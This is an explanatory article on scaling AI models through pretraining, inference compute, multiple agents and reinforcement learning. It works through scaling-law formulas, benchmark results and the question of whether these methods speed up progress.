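# Scaling AI by inference compute and reinforcement learning, and whether it speeds up progress

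## From bigger models to several ways of using compute

Scaling an AI model means improving it by spending more resources on it. For most of the history of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in practice this meant building a larger model and training it on more text. Since 2024, developers have also put fast-growing amounts of computation, or compute, into a later stage of training called reinforcement learning and into the work a finished model does while it answers. Researchers disagree about how these newer uses of compute affect the pace of progress. Some expect them to raise it permanently, some expect them to raise it for only a few years, and others think research ideas matter more than added compute of any kind.

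### Pretraining and its scaling law

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. A large model has tens or hundreds of billions of them. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, a developer feeds the model existing text and adjusts the parameters step by step to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

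The usual measure of success is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity or just the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, and the loss for a test text is the average over all its tokens. A token given a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one given 5% has a loss of 3.0, so a lower loss means better prediction.

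Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a rule of thumb for the total. To process one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then needs a pass backwards through the model, to work out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

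C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind's figure is 5.8 × 10^23, so the approximation is good enough to be useful.

Kaplan and colleagues, who worked mostly at OpenAI, mainly found that the loss falls along a smooth power law as parameters, data or compute grow. Some of these trends held across seven orders of magnitude (a factor of ten million). Under a power law, every doubling has the same proportional effect. Doubling the parameters, for instance, multiplied the loss by 0.95. Such a fitted formula is called a scaling law. Scaling laws were commercially valuable because, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out, companies could make very large investments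 with some confidence about what they would get.

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most of any increase in compute to make models larger, advice that later work corrected. With ten times the compute, they said, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice, training both GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and Gopher on about 300 billion tokens despite their different sizes.

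Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, both the model and the number of tokens should be about 3.2 times larger. They attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the parameters shrink over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for all their models, which distorted the comparison between short and long runs, and many of their models were also very small. To test the new rule, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, against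 Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. The team acknowledged that this was only one comparison at full scale.

The same paper supplied the formula that researchers still use:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the next word of real text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the penalty for using a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on a finite amount of data, D. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers find all five constants by fitting the formula to the results of training runs.

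The constants that DeepMind first published were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Epoch AI, refitted them to 240 data points recovered from a figure in the original paper and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.0, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.4 and b = 0.3658. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as one of the DeepMind authors confirmed. Its constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself.

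The corrected formula suggests that Gopher lacked training data. It adds 0.050 to Gopher's loss for limited model size and 0.132 for limited data, giving a predicted loss of 1.999. For Chinchilla, the other DeepMind model, it adds 0.082 and 0.075, giving 1.974. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.025 lower, but it scored more than seven points higher on MMLU. The formula also predicts steeply diminishing returns. Using ten times Chinchilla's compute, with the increase split evenly between model size and data, would lower the predicted loss to 1.921, removing about a third of the loss that more training could remove.

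A single ratio of tokens to parameters can suit budgets of very different sizes because the best ratio depends only weakly on compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this by replacing D in the formula with C/(6N) and finding the N that gives the lowest loss. The best ratio D/N then varies with compute as C^((a − b)/(a + b)). The exponents a and b are nearly equal, so the power is close to zero. With Epoch AI's constants, ten times the compute changes the best ratio by about 6%.

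The formula minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards, so a developer who expects heavy use has a reason to train a smaller model for longer than the formula suggests. It also treats all tokens alike, regardless of their quality. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training about 12 times more compute-efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than Chinchilla's, so the relative contributions of data and recipes may differ at the scale of commercial models.

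### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers then make it more useful through further training, called post-training. One form is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score often comes from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, since no human has to judge each attempt. An RL environment consists of the task, the setting in which the model attempts it, and the scoring method. A coding environment, for example, might contain a faulty program, the tools to edit and run it, and hidden tests.

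Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. This is a simplification, but it explains why nobody proposes replacing pretraining with RL. RL builds on a model's successful attempts, so it has nothing to build on if the model never succeeds at a task.

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation used to run a trained model. Running the model requires only the forward pass, so each token takes about 2N operations, not counting the extra computation needed for very long texts. A developer can therefore increase inference compute without changing the model by having it write more. A chain of thought is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, and a reasoning model is one trained with RL to use a long chain of thought productively.

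A model of Chinchilla's size uses about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a 500-token answer takes 7 × 10^13 FLOP. An answer with a 20,000-token chain of thought takes 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP, or forty times as much. Pretraining the model takes as much compute as about 200 million of these long answers, which would be a lot for a laboratory experiment but not for a popular product.

Developers can also run several copies of a model at once. In the simplest arrangement, the copies answer the same question independently and the system returns the most common answer. In more elaborate arrangements, the copies are agents, which are models that use tools and take actions over many steps, and they divide the work among themselves.

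That gives five main scaling axes, quantities that a developer can increase to get better results:

| Scaling axis | What increases | When the developer or user pays |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Size of the model | Once in training, and again at every use, because each token costs more |
| Data | Text in pretraining | Once |
| RL compute | Attempts at scored tasks in training | Once |
| Inference compute per task | Tokens the model writes before it answers | At every use |
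| Number of agents | Copies of the model at work on a task | At every use |

### The turn of late 2024

Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That month OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on average on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for the existing model GPT-4o. o1 reached 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts per problem. Its accuracy rose both with more RL and with more time spent on each problem, and OpenAI said the constraints on this kind of scaling differed substantially from those on pretraining.

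Two months later, several news outlets reported that pretraining was delivering less than developers had hoped. In the Reuters article *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI as current methods*, Hu and Tong (2024) quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Three unnamed sources told them of delays and disappointing results at the major laboratories trying to surpass GPT-4. Hardware faults could make large training runs fail, and researchers might not know how good a model was until the end of a run lasting months. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* relayed an OpenAI employee's account that the company's next large model, known internally as Orion, was better at language tasks but perhaps no better at coding.

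Many people blamed a shortage of text. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has around 300 trillion tokens of text, while leading models were trained on roughly 15 trillion. If parameters grow in step with data, training on twenty times the data would take 400 times the compute, more than the usual increase from one GPT generation to the next. But not all of those tokens are worth training on, and Caputo observes that companies were apparently running into trouble already.

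The reports relied heavily on anonymous sources and, even if accurate, concerned only one stage of development. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), made this point at the time, arguing that post-training was still yielding gains and that o1 had opened another route. OpenAI had also built and launched o1 before the November headlines, so the new methods can't have been merely a reaction to them.

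GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seemed to confirm the change of direction. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI made this choice mostly because of marginal returns. Tripling a small post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling a large pretraining budget, and the new post-training techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and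 OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

The estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. The company's tenfold saving, a rough figure based on limited data, also did not make pretraining unimportant.

Pretraining has continued. In April 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the company's forthcoming model Spud as "a new pre-train", and Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* placed it with Anthropic's Mythos in a new class of larger models. Firmer evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a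 year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

These data suggest a different reading of the 2024 reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. So pretraining at OpenAI did nearly stall for a time, but the loss fell when the company trained a bigger model. The stall looks more like a decision about where to use compute than a sign that the method had stopped working. The chart calls for some caution because the test set is small, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. It also plots loss against date, whereas Raschka would like to see loss plotted against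 training compute, which would help separate larger runs from more efficient ones.

### Three meanings of "faster progress"

People who say that the new axes have made AI progress faster may mean different things. Suppose an index of AI capability stands at 100 and has been rising by 6 points a year when a new method arrives. The method might produce a one-off jump, where the index gains 6 extra points in the first year and then goes back to rising by 6 a year. It might produce a temporary faster trend, where the index rises by 14 points a year for two years and then by 6 again. Or it might produce a lasting faster trend of 14 points a year.

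| Years after the new method (invented figures) | No new method | One-off jump | Temporary faster trend | Lasting faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 112 | 114 | 114 |
| 2 | 112 | 118 | 128 | 128 |
| 3 | 118 | 124 | 134 | 142 |
| 5 | 130 | 136 | 146 | 170 |
| 10 | 160 | 166 | 176 | 240 |

The one-off jump brings every later level forward by one year. With the temporary trend, the lead grows to two years and eight months and then stops growing. The lead keeps growing only with the lasting trend, and it reaches 80 points after ten years.

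After one year, the jump and the faster trends in the table differ by 2 points, which ordinary measurement error could hide. After two years, the temporary and lasting trends have still produced identical results. A forecaster who wants to tell them apart before the third year has to argue from the mechanism, that is, from how much further developers can scale each axis and at what cost.

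## How more computation at answer time improves results

Developers and users can use more inference compute on a task in four main ways. They can have the model write a longer chain of thought, make many independent attempts, or search over partial solutions, or they can split the work among several agents. All four can improve results, but how much they help depends largely on whether the model, a program or a person can recognise a good answer.

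### A longer chain of thought

A model does a fixed amount of computation per token. If a question takes more steps than that allows, the model can't produce the answer as its next token unless it has memorised the answer. A chain of thought avoids this limit because the model reads its own earlier tokens as input. To multiply 47 by 86, it can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add the two to get 4,042. Each step is easy, and the text stores the intermediate results. A longer chain also gives the model room to check a result, find a mistake and try another approach. Reinforcement learning strengthens these behaviours.

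Additional compute at answer time brings diminishing returns. OpenAI's launch charts for o1, reproduced in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, put compute on a logarithmic axis, so a steady climb means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute. If going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 adds ten points, adding another ten requires going to 100,000.

The amount of text a model can read at once, called its context window, is also limited. For longer tasks, developers use compaction, in which the model periodically replaces the older part of its text with a summary. This lets the model continue almost indefinitely, but the summary may omit details that matter later.

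### Many attempts and a way to choose

Suppose a model solves a certain task with probability p each time it tries. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If it makes k attempts that do not influence each other, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02 and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%.

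| Attempts (p = 0.02) | Chance that at least one is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 228 | 99% |

But the user still has to find the correct attempt. Out of 100 attempts, about two will be correct, so someone who picks one at random will be right about 2% of the time. A single attempt would be right just as often and use a hundredth of the compute.

A majority vote doesn't help when the correct answer is rare. If 5% of the attempts end in the same wrong answer and fewer end in the correct one, the wrong answer will usually win, and adding attempts makes this more certain. Voting helps when the correct answer is already the most common one but a single attempt often misses it, which is how it raised o1's score on the AIME exam.

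If a program checks every attempt and never makes a mistake, the chance of ending up with a correct answer can reach the full 87%. If it accepts every correct attempt but also 5% of the wrong ones, it will accept about two correct and five wrong attempts out of 100, so a random pick from those is correct about 29% of the time. More attempts don't help, because they add correct and wrong candidates in the same proportion. If the checker accepts only 0.1% of the wrong attempts, the chance of ending up with a correct answer is about 84%.

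In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with automated tests that check proposed fixes. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, it solved 56% at least once, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. They found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, often rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in attempts.

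The formula explains this pattern once tasks differ in difficulty. The model repairs some faults easily and others almost never. If every fault had a 15.9% chance of repair per attempt, 250 attempts would have repaired practically all of them. Suppose four tasks have success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Ten attempts at each give an expected coverage of 19%, a hundred give 43% and a thousand give 68%. Each tenfold increase makes the model likely to solve roughly one more task. No number of attempts will solve a task with p = 0.

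Brown and colleagues say that higher coverage directly improves performance in coding and formal proofs, where a program can verify the answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how much this depends on the task. The researchers let six models submit up to 999 answers during a single attempt at a task. In one condition, they told the model after each submission whether its answer was correct, and in the other, only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with feedback on correctness and 9.3 without.

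A user would get less than even the 9.3 points, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, because models that reached a correct answer kept it.

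Feedback made no significant difference to success on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, or on TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line. One likely reason is that the models could run code and check their own work on both benchmarks.

### Search over partial solutions

Checking only finished attempts wastes compute when the mistake comes early. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 68% of the time. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.68^10, or about 2%. A hundred attempts take 1,000 steps and include at least one correct solution about 87% of the time. If the system could check every step and immediately retry the wrong ones, it would need about 1.5 tries per step on average, or about 15 steps per solution.

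Real systems approximate this with a process reward model, a second model that scores partial solutions. The system generates several possible next steps and continues from the most promising. The savings are usually far smaller than in the example because the scores are unreliable. A step can look promising and lead nowhere, and the system may discard the only route that would have worked.

Developers also combine search with parallel attempts, choosing how many solution paths to run and how far to take each one. The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* describes AutoTTS, in which the coding agent Claude Code wrote rules for starting, extending and dropping paths. It tested the rules on stored solutions, so the experiments took little compute. On mathematics benchmarks, the best rules used about 70% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 64 answers, at the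 same accuracy. Better software can therefore reduce the inference compute needed for a given result, just as better training recipes reduce the training compute needed.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

If extra inference compute improves a model's answers, a developer could train a weaker model and use more compute for each answer. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) is an early measurement of this tradeoff. It used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. Before each move, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations, guided by its neural network. Jones trained about 200 models on Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, with boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He then varied how many positions some of the 9 × 9 models explored per move, from 1 to 512.

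With ten times more training compute, a system needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. Jones was surprised that training compute and inference compute could replace each other so easily. He suggested that this is because search needs to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

At Jones's rate, replacing 100 times more training compute takes 15 × 15, or 225, times more search, so the result does not support a rule that it takes 1,000 times more inference compute. At the same rate, 1,000 times more search would replace about 350 times more training, but his experiment did not cover that range. The rate also comes from a single game, in which a program can simulate every move exactly.

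Training compute is used once, while answer-time compute is used again with every answer. Suppose training a model takes as much compute as using it a million times. Cutting the training compute to a tenth saves the equivalent of 900,000 uses, but if each use then takes 15 times as much compute, the extra compute cancels that saving after about 64,000 uses. Replacing training compute with answer-time compute therefore suits a few difficult problems better than a popular product.

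According to the summary in *Test-Time Compute Scaling*, Snell and colleagues studied two ways to use more computation at answer time in language models in 2024. One was search guided by a process reward model, and the other adapted the model's distribution of answers to the question. In favourable cases, a model could match or beat one 14 times larger when the method was chosen according to the question's difficulty. By the 6ND rule, the smaller model takes a fourteenth of the training compute if both are trained on the same number of tokens. However, extra attempts can't replace a larger model on questions that the smaller one never gets right.

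### How much larger budgets help current models

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much their six models gained from token budgets larger than evaluators usually allow. They ran each model on every task five times with feedback and five times without.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Increase | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 |
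| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small, but the budget rose by only 40% and all six models were still improving at the end, so the result doesn't show a plateau. Scores on HealthBench barely rose with 625 times more tokens, which is clearer evidence of one. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

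The best way to use a compute budget also differed by task. Splitting it across several independent attempts worked best on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model just answers a question. It worked worst on tasks where the model builds something step by step, such as a program, because each new attempt has to start again.

Longer tasks need much larger token budgets. AISI compared the time human experts take with the tokens models use on 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. On these rounded figures, a task 60 times longer takes about 1,000 times as many tokens. A budget that is generous for short tasks can therefore be too small to complete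 longer ones. In one simulated cyberattack, which takes a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### Long runs and several agents

The most detailed study of long runs is *EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's AI research team, Seed. It includes 134 tasks in science, software engineering, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Each task keeps an agent busy for at least 12 hours, and human experts took 57 hours on average. The agent can test its work locally and submit it to a separate system that scores it against hidden criteria and returns feedback.

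Seed ran five models three times on each task and recorded the average of the best scores so far:

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Every model kept improving as it ran longer, but more and more slowly. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between two and four hours, but only 4.1 between four and eight. The choice of model mattered more than a long running time. GPT-5.4 needed 12 hours to reach the score that Opus 4.8 had after two.

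Seed describes the averages with a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when the time axis is logarithmic:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the curve reaches half of S_max, and β is its steepness. If t_mid were one hour and β were 0.5 (both invented values), an agent would reach 50% of its maximum after one hour, 67% after four and 80% after sixteen.

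The team derives the curve from a simple model of progress. The parts of a task that the agent has solved help it solve the rest, so progress is slow at first, when the agent has little to build on, and slow again at the end, when little is left to do. The rate of progress is therefore proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share of the task solved. If time is measured on a logarithmic scale, because harder parts require exponentially more searching, the result is the log-sigmoid.

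The curves fit very closely, with an R² of at least 0.997 for each model (1 would be perfect). A curve that the team fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within about a point. But this supports the theory less than it seems to, because the best score so far can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the long plateaus and sudden jumps of individual runs. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. The horizontal axis shows hours, so a model that writes tokens faster does more computation in the same time.

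Seed also tested whether agents gain from experience or only from having more attempts. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run and 36.1 as the best of six fresh two-hour runs. Keeping its files, notes and feedback therefore added about seven points. The agent's parameters do not change during the run, so it "learns" only by keeping this material.

The paper claims that "agent learning speed" doubles about every three months. Learning speed means the points an agent gains in its first two hours on 18 tasks, which Seed chose because different models start them with similar scores, around 7 out of 100. This gain was about eight times larger for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, than for GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. The doubling compares successive models; no single agent in the study speeds up like this, and each one's progress slows over a run. Chen (2026)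 misread the result in the South China Morning Post article *China's ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom*, which said that agents can double their learning speed every three months by interacting with real-world environments. The trend covers only about seven months, and it can't continue for long on the same tasks, because an agent that starts at 7 can gain at most 93 points.

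Adding agents can get more done in the same number of hours. Typically a lead agent divides the task, hands the parts to others and combines their results. This helps most when the parts are independent. If half of a ten-hour job has to happen in sequence and four agents share the other half equally, the job still takes 6.25 hours, plus coordination time.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) tested teams of agents on 49 EdgeBench tasks, scored from 0 to 1. After 12 hours, a single agent averaged 0.185, while teams in which the lead agent could add two or four others averaged 0.192 and 0.198. The larger team scored about 7% higher than the single agent, a modest gain for up to four extra agents. This is only early evidence, since results may depend heavily on how the team is structured and trained.

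### Scaling beyond what the model saw in training

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research institute Forethought, James Tillman (2026) argues that some models can now benefit from far more compute per task than they used during training. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation. For example, if a model were trained with RL on chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens, its answers would keep improving at a million tokens or more, whereas without compute extrapolation they would stop improving at 100,000.

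Tillman defines N as the amount of compute per task such that 99% of all training compute goes to tasks using N or less. A method shows compute extrapolation if the model's performance keeps rising when it uses more than N on a task. Tillman uses the 99th percentile because the maximum is too sensitive to outliers. Suppose a training run includes two million tasks that use 10^17 FLOP each and one that uses 10^21. The model will have learned very little from that one task, yet it would raise the maximum 10,000-fold. Because the task accounts for only about 0.5% of training compute, N remains 10^17.

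He describes the degree of extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising, so a model that improves up to 20N has a ceiling of 20. The slope compares the gains beyond N with those below it. Let f be a curve fitted to performance below N. At a larger amount of compute C, the slope is the number p for which

performance = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

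This p is unrelated to the success rate in the earlier formula. Suppose a model scores 50 at N, and its score had been rising by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. If the trend continued, it would score 60 at 10N. If it scores 55 instead, the slope is 0.5. A slope of 1 means that scaling works as well beyond N as it did before, and a slope of 0 means that extra compute no longer helps.

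Tillman thinks that o1 and R1, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lacked compute extrapolation, and calls the evidence for this "pretty good". He thinks developers began to master it only in the past year, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects it to work best where a model can easily recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. Even if a much longer chain of thought would not have helped o1, repeated sampling with a vote over 64 attempts did.

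The AISI results partly fit this account. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of their successors did. On a set of cybersecurity tasks, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and that its model had used an average of three hours of high-end compute per question. The best current models can evidently benefit from large budgets, at least in these fields.

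None of this establishes that the models are extrapolating, because, as Tillman acknowledges, people outside the companies do not know how much compute the models used per task in training. A newer model may improve for longer because it makes better use of compute beyond that amount, or because its developer raised the amount by training it on longer tasks. In the second case, developers would have to keep paying for longer training tasks to extend the range over which inference compute helps.

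## How more reinforcement learning improves results

RL changes the model's parameters, so it can improve every answer the model gives afterwards, whereas extra inference compute improves only the answer it is used for. Most published research on scaling RL uses mathematics problems with verifiable rewards.

### One training step

Suppose a developer trains a model on a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes eight solutions, each with its own chain of thought. The solutions differ because the model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A program then gives each solution a score of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. If two of the eight are right, the group's average score is 0.25.

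The training algorithm next works out how far each solution is above or below that average. Researchers call the result the advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation here is 0.433, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the correct solutions slightly more probable and those of the wrong solutions slightly less probable. The algorithm also limits how far the probabilities can move at once. A real training step does this for dozens or hundreds of problems together, and the updated model then makes new attempts.

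DeepSeek researchers introduced this method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in 2024. Earlier methods needed a second network to estimate an attempt's expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, as *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains.

The best-known early use of RL with verifiable rewards is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its training used two automatic rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for following the required format (*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning*, 2026). The model learned to check and reflect on its own work, although DeepSeek did not reward particular reasoning steps. An experimental version, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to RL without first imitating worked solutions. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri,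 Madaan and colleagues, 2025), R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out two weaknesses of this kind of training. All the tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains a false start, training reinforces the false start too. And if every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that problem, because every score equals the average. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in a group about 85% of the time. With a success rate of 0.1%, that rises to 98%.

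Problems that the model always solves are useless for the same reason. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as the model improves, so the supply of RL environments could be a bottleneck.

RL also provides little information per token. In the standard set-up that Khatri and colleagues used, each step consists of 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, and each attempt can be up to 14,336 tokens long. The model may therefore write up to 11 million tokens per step and get only 768 scores of right or wrong. In pretraining, it would learn from predicting each of those 11 million tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord sees this as one reason to expect low returns from RL compute.

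### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, wanted to predict the result of a long RL run from its early stages, as scaling laws do for pretraining. They fitted this curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate, the share of correct attempts on problems held back from training, after C GPU-hours of RL. R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The curve has the same S-shape as the one ByteDance's Seed team fitted to agents' scores over 12 hours, but here training is changing the model's parameters.

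In a hypothetical run with R0 = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is 0.40 after 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.56 after 100,000 and 0.596 after 1,000,000. The first tenfold increase uses 90,000 more GPU-hours and raises the pass rate by 0.16, while the second uses 900,000 more and raises it by about 0.03.

A developer can improve such a run by making it more efficient or by raising its ceiling. If B were 2, the run would reach 0.596 after 100,000 GPU-hours instead of a million, but it would still never pass 0.6. If A were 0.7 and B still 1, the run would reach 0.65 after 100,000 GPU-hours, more than the original run could achieve with any amount of compute.

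The study took over 400,000 GPU-hours. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times every 100 training steps. They compared individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. For each of these runs, they fitted the curve to the first half and checked it against the second.

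The largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, or about four days on 1,000 processors. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest. ScaleRL had an estimated ceiling of 0.61, higher than those of the four published recipes it was compared with. Some methods that did better at small budgets fell behind at large ones, so a researcher who runs only a short experiment can choose the wrong recipe unless they also estimate each recipe's ceiling.

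| Design choice | Main effect in the study |
|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different loss function, the formula that turns advantages into parameter changes | Higher ceiling |
| More problems per step | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Higher ceiling |
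| Writing new attempts while training on earlier ones continues | Greater efficiency |
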